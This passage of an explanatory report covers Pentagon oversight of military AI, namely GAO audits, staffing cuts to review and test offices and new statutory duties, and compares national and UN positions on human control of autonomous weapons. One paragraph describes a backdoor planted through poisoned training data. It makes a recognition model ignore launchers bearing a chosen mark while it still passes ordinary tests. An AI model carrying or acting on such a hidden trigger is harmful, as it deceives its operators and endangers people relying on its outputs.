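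Even a random sample of ten use cases would leave wide uncertainty. If three of the ten officials did not know about monitoring, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole department would run from about 7 to 65 per cent, or roughly 25 to 245 of the 378 use cases. GAO's sample supports weaker conclusions still, because it took one case from each of ten components, and some components have far more projects than others.

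A small sample can prove that a problem exists, but it is much weaker evidence that a problem is absent. GAO's survey shows that in the summer of 2025, four years after the memo, officials in charge of at least three projects did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment. But if one in ten of all projects had a serious flaw, a random sample of ten would include none of the flawed projects about 35 per cent of the time.

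### Who is left to help and to check?

The Responsible AI Division, part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, is supposed to help components apply the tenets. The department authorised ten posts for it in 2023, but only three were filled by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved the office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering.

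The division also runs a council where components discuss problems with Responsible AI. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so it was inactive for most or all of the survey. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO they had difficulties in those months that collaboration could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists differing interpretations of the guidance among components as one problem such a council could settle. The council still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it must meet.

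The Pentagon has cut testing more deeply. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its independent test office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered, but the proposed budget cut could shrink the office again.

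The office had 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list in 2025. That is about 1.4 programmes per post with 126 posts, and almost 6 with 30. Actual workloads differ because some posts are administrative and military staff do part of the work. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff told auditors they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A crew that knows a missile seeker fails in fog, for example, can choose another weapon.

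The staff also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition". Directive 3000.09's testing requirements apply to every purchasing route, but enforcing them depends on someone noticing when a programme skips a test.

On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA (2026) cites Marine Corps guidance that "super intelligence" covers the same technologies and that the rules on responsible use have not changed. The renaming therefore does not relax the tenets or fill the vacant posts.

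The office's mission may matter more than its name. The Pentagon's announcement, reproduced by Soldier Systems (2026), describes the office as responsible for putting these tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale". It also oversees whether components use AI responsibly. When a launch date conflicts with a safety check, its leaders have to choose between these two duties. The Responsible AI Division had three people to argue for the safety check.

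### What Congress ordered for fiscal 2026

Congress has begun to write some AI duties into law, which gives them more force than a memo. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires a framework for securing the AI systems the Pentagon buys. The department must include the framework in its purchasing rules and its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*. Suppliers would then have to meet the requirements to win contracts.

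Security here means protecting a model from interference and theft. An enemy who tampered with the training data, for example, could teach a recognition program to ignore any launcher with a certain mark painted on its roof. The program would pass ordinary tests and fail when the enemy chose. But even a perfectly secure model can make ordinary recognition errors, such as mistaking a fuel tanker for a launcher.

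Section 1533 of the same act required the Pentagon to set up a team by 1 June 2026 to assess how well its AI models work, and to finish a common framework for doing so a year later. This could help with the gaps that GAO found, because every component would have to judge its models by the same standards. The team will also need specialists like those the Responsible AI Division has struggled to hire.

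The first status report on the security framework was due in mid-June. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline or the one for the assessment team. The report goes to congressional committees, so the Pentagon could have delivered it on time without the public hearing about it.

### The Pentagon's answer and the cost of delay

The Pentagon accepted by email both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication, so the delay means little by itself. GAO's older recommendations give more reason to doubt that the Pentagon will act. In 2023 GAO asked it to set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed and produced a plan in August 2024, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further. GAO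 has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act.

Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September that they were increasingly concerned that agencies had put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. Hegseth, however, called committee cycles of months and years unacceptable in a speech at SpaceX in January, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

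He has a point, because delay can kill people too. Palantir did not add functions to Maven for rechecking the intelligence behind a target until after the strike on the school in Minab. If a similar tool had been ready before the war and a review had held it up, the review would have been partly to blame. The same would be true if a review kept a counter-drone turret in a warehouse while drones attacked a base.

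Whether a review saves lives overall depends on how long it takes and how many flaws it catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new tool would save two lives a month but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would kill 200 people, and that a review would catch 80 per cent of such flaws. On average, the review would save 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = 16 lives. A six-month delay would lose 12 lives that the tool would have saved, so the review would be worth doing. A nine-month delay would lose 18, so the review would do more harm than good.

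This supports Hegseth's complaint about slow committees, but it is a poor argument for cutting the people who do the reviews. With too few staff, a review either takes longer, so more lives are lost to delay, or becomes shallower and catches fewer flaws. In the example, a three-month review of the same quality would save 16 lives and lose 6 to delay, while a six-month review that caught only 40 per cent of flaws would save 8 and lose 12.

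The Pentagon's 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because troops are quicker to use systems they trust. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". His claim is true of most testing, since a commander wants to know whether a program can recognise a launcher in bad weather. It is less true of limits that protect civilians but delay the mission or make it less effective, and the department has to decide how much of either it will accept.

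## What have other states and international bodies agreed about human control?

Governments broadly agree that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but no treaty specifies how much control they must have over a weapon that selects its own targets. In November 2026, governments at UN-backed talks in Geneva gave diplomats two more years to draft an international instrument on such weapons, but did not decide whether it will be binding. All the international promises that also cover decision-support software are voluntary.

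### One loitering munition, six standards

A *loitering munition* is a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. An officer might send one to search a valley for an hour and attack any missile launcher it recognises. The officer can abort the attack while the radio link works, but nobody approves the particular launcher before the drone attacks it. Pentagon policy classes this as an autonomous weapon and requires senior review.

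The United Kingdom requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2022 defence AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, explains that this could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. The officer in the example has set an area, a time limit and a type of target, so the launch could meet the British standard even if jamming cut the link a minute later.

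NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the Pentagon's five. NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility and for a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not require a person to approve each target.

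China has proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which its 2022 paper for the UN talks defines by five features: they are lethal, have no human control during their entire mission, cannot be stopped once they start, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all five, so a ban would restrict China very little. The paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people must be able to stop at any time. If jamming cuts the link to the munition in the valley, the munition falls into neither category, because people can no longer stop it but it doesn't have all five unacceptable features.

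Russia has defined a lethal autonomous weapon as fully autonomous uncrewed equipment, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any operator involvement. A loitering munition is arguably ordnance, in which case the definition would exclude it. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law of war, but in September 2026 its delegate said that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of control, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

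Israel has told the UN talks that people can exercise judgment throughout a weapon's life, including when they design it, test it and decide to use it. On this view, people could exercise much of the judgment about the launcher before the officer knows about the valley.

| Standard | What it asks of people | The munition in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Allowed after senior review |
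| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Allowed if the limits on area, time and target give enough control |
| NATO | Clear responsibility and a way to disengage | Allowed, with the details left to members |
| China | Human control and the ability to stop the weapon | Acceptable while the link works, unclear afterwards |
| Russia | Control in whatever form each state chooses | Allowed, and possibly outside Russia's definition |
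| Israel | Judgment at some stage of the weapon's life | Allowed if design, testing and the launch decision involved enough judgment |

The third column is an interpretation, since no government has published a ruling on this case. But none of the six standards clearly prohibits the launch, and none requires anyone to look at the launcher before the munition hits it.

### The UN weapons talks

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. Members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

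From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on what an agreement might contain. Their draft had two tiers. The first would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, such as those unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians. The second would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area and the length of the mission. The munition in the valley would probably fall into the second tier.

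The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It includes a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. It creates no new legal obligations.

Even the description of the weapons took a long time to settle. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the same experts, covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The chair was still circulating suggestions for the paragraph containing this description on 31 August, the first day of the final session, according to a document list from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). A UN transcript shows that, before the report was adopted, he put on record his understanding that the test is what a weapon can do, regardless of its intended purpose.

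Pentagon policy puts more weight on how forces use a weapon. In a US statement to the UN, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a missile that can recognise tanks is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the tank, but can count as autonomous if it loiters over an area to find one. Under the chair's test, a missile with that ability seems to count as autonomous in both cases. However, the agreed text apparently also exempts weapons used against a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, which is hard to reconcile with a test based only on capability.

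The chair said that a particular formation identified by the attackers is a specific group, while a category such as "missile launchers" is not. The munition in the valley is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN text. Neither his explanation nor the Pentagon's directive settles what happens when a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

### What the September text requires

The chair and Türkiye's delegate described the central requirement as "control and human judgment". This wording clearly requires the judgment to be human, but it is less clear whether the control must be too. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reads it as requiring both to be human.

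Türkiye, which makes loitering munitions, put on record that it does not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also believes weapons may perform functions autonomously within limits a person authorised beforehand. If other countries accept this reading, the officer's limits on area, time and target could satisfy the text, as they could the British standard.

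The experts also removed several ideas from earlier drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. It no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

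Losing the references to reliability and predictability probably matters most, because engineers can test for both. For example, a rule could require the munition to identify launchers correctly in a given share of realistic trials. The chair said the text still requires that people can understand the effects of using a weapon in different circumstances. That could serve some of the same purpose, but a government would find it easier to claim to understand a weapon than to publish the weapon's error rate.

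### Two more years

The experts' report went to the CCW's five-yearly review conference, which ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open negotiations on a set of rules. By September, 70 CCW members, about 55 per cent, had said they supported negotiations, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

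The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. In Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni says the work will clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate, so the two tiers remain.

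Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though it misses the secretary-general's deadline of 2026 for a finished treaty. Campaigners called it a delay. The review conference in 2021 had also told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus", according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, but it asked them for "possible measures", whereas they now have to produce an instrument. That is a modest step forward, because the instrument could still be a set of guidelines and a single country can still block it in 2028.

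### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions on autonomous weapons, but they are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed them by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2023, 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024, and 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution that, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called for negotiations on an instrument.

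Support for the resolutions has stayed roughly level while the requests in them have become more ambitious. The 2023 resolution was mainly a request for a report from the secretary-general. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025, joining Russia, which had opposed them from the start.

These votes show that a large majority could open negotiations outside the CCW. Countries frustrated by slow UN talks on landmines did something similar in the 1990s and produced the Ottawa Convention. The United States never joined, although over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. Five European countries that border Russia have since left the treaty because they want mines for their own defence.

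### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC (2026) published its proposals in August, before the experts' last session. It wants a binding treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the others to "military objectives by nature". These are inherently military objects, such as tanks and missile launchers. A bridge or a school can also become a lawful target if an army uses it militarily, but software cannot easily detect such use.

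The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable. The munition in the valley might be legal under these rules, because its target, a launcher, is military by nature. Using it would be illegal if the officer told it to attack any truck or any armed person. The rules would also prohibit setting an autonomous weapon to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, as Ukrainian investigators say Russia did in Zaporizhzhia.

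This standard is much clearer than "appropriate" judgment or "context-appropriate" involvement, because a lawyer could check a weapon's list of targets against it before launch. But meeting it would not guarantee that the weapon recognised its targets correctly.

### The case for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that machines cannot apply some of the existing rules. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, and Georgia Haines, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, worries that autonomous weapons will miss signs a person would understand from context. This is a good argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It is weaker for those that target launchers, although a launcher's crew may also try to surrender.

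Austria argues that without a treaty there will be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The six standards above support this claim. They could all allow the same munition, but for different reasons, and an officer working with allies might have to satisfy several of them at once.

Campaigners also fear that autonomous weapons will become cheap enough for terrorists and repressive governments. WGCU describes a swarm that someone could program to kill everybody carrying a poster. A treaty would not bind terrorists, but it could restrict exports of finished weapons. It could do much less to restrict components, because the small computers in Russia's drones are ordinary commercial products.

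Opponents of extra restrictions reply that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing case for such restrictions, and claimed that these weapons could significantly reduce harm. Even the UN General Assembly recognised, in its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. For example, a munition that aborts whenever it detects a person near the launcher might be safer than an artillery barrage.

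The law already applies, but it does not specify how large the valley may be, or how long the munition may search before the officer's knowledge of who is there is out of date. A treaty could set such limits, or at least require every government to set and publish its own. During the expert talks in March, the Red Cross argued that the text should do more than restate the law, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the negotiations.

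Verification is a more serious difficulty. A software update could allow a munition that once needed an operator's approval to find and attack targets without it, and an inspector looking at its wings and warhead would see no difference. Investigators might find out after an attack, if the computer survives and its code isn't encrypted. The ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed by consensus in 1995, is an encouraging precedent, but armies had little need for those weapons, whereas many badly want drones that keep working under jamming.

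The treaty's value would depend largely on who joined. If Russia, the United States and Israel stayed out, it would not bind some of the states most likely to use these weapons. It might still influence them, as the Ottawa Convention may have influenced American practice on landmines, but recent departures from that convention show that restraint can weaken quickly when governments feel threatened. A treaty limited to the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people would probably be easier to explain and monitor than one that tried to define the right amount of human control for every weapon.

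### Promises without a treaty

The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. In 2023 it launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The endorsing countries promised, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of weapons, test systems rigorously, train staff to guard against automation bias, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the declaration, but it is unclear how much weight the administration gives it.

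A separate series of summits, known as REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has lost support from the largest powers:

- *The Hague, February 2023*: both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action.
- *Seoul, September 2024*: 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint".
- *A Coruña, Spain, February 2026*: 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. They included the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine, but neither the United States nor China.

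The Spanish declaration's commitments were fairly mild, such as affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information about oversight where national security allowed. If the two largest military powers will not sign the declaration, they are unlikely to accept a strict treaty soon.

### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This narrow agreement is not legally binding and includes no means of checking compliance.

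In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France had made a broader commitment to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the information used to make the decision. Suppose an AI system misreads satellite data, reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, and a president has six minutes to decide. If the president orders a launch, the order complies with the US-Chinese statement because a human made the decision. The 2022 commitment would also require people to be involved in producing the warning.

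An early version of the US-led declaration included the 2022 wording, but the final version did not. The 2024 REAIM blueprint included it again, but China did not endorse the blueprint.

### Which commitments reach decision-support software?

The CCW talks deal with weapons that engage targets without human intervention. If software recommends a target and an officer approves it, the strike is outside their scope, however little time the officer had. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warns that decision-support systems could significantly increase civilian deaths but escape attention because a person is formally in charge. A treaty based on the September text would cover neither Israel's Lavender nor the Pentagon's Maven.

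| Commitment | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|
| CCW experts' text, 2026 | No |
| Red Cross treaty proposal | No |
| UK standard on human involvement in weapons | No, though the UK's general principles for defence AI do |
| China's definition of unacceptable weapons | No |
| NATO's six principles | Yes, they cover all AI applications |
| US-led Political Declaration | Yes, it covers military AI in general |
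| REAIM documents | Yes |
| US, UK and French nuclear promise, 2022 | Yes, through the word "informing" |
| US-Chinese nuclear statement, 2024 | Only the final decision |

In 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee also approved a resolution on AI across the whole military domain, not just in weapons, by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The resolution asked for countries' views and a report from the secretary-general, but did not set any limits.

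Existing law still applies to a strike that software recommends. Commanders must take feasible precautions to confirm that the target is military, whether an analyst or Maven suggested it. But neither this duty nor the voluntary commitments specify how long a reviewer should have or how old the intelligence may be. NATO's principles apply to its own version of Maven, which it bought in 2025, but its members have not publicly agreed on a minimum review time or a maximum error rate for the targets the system suggests.
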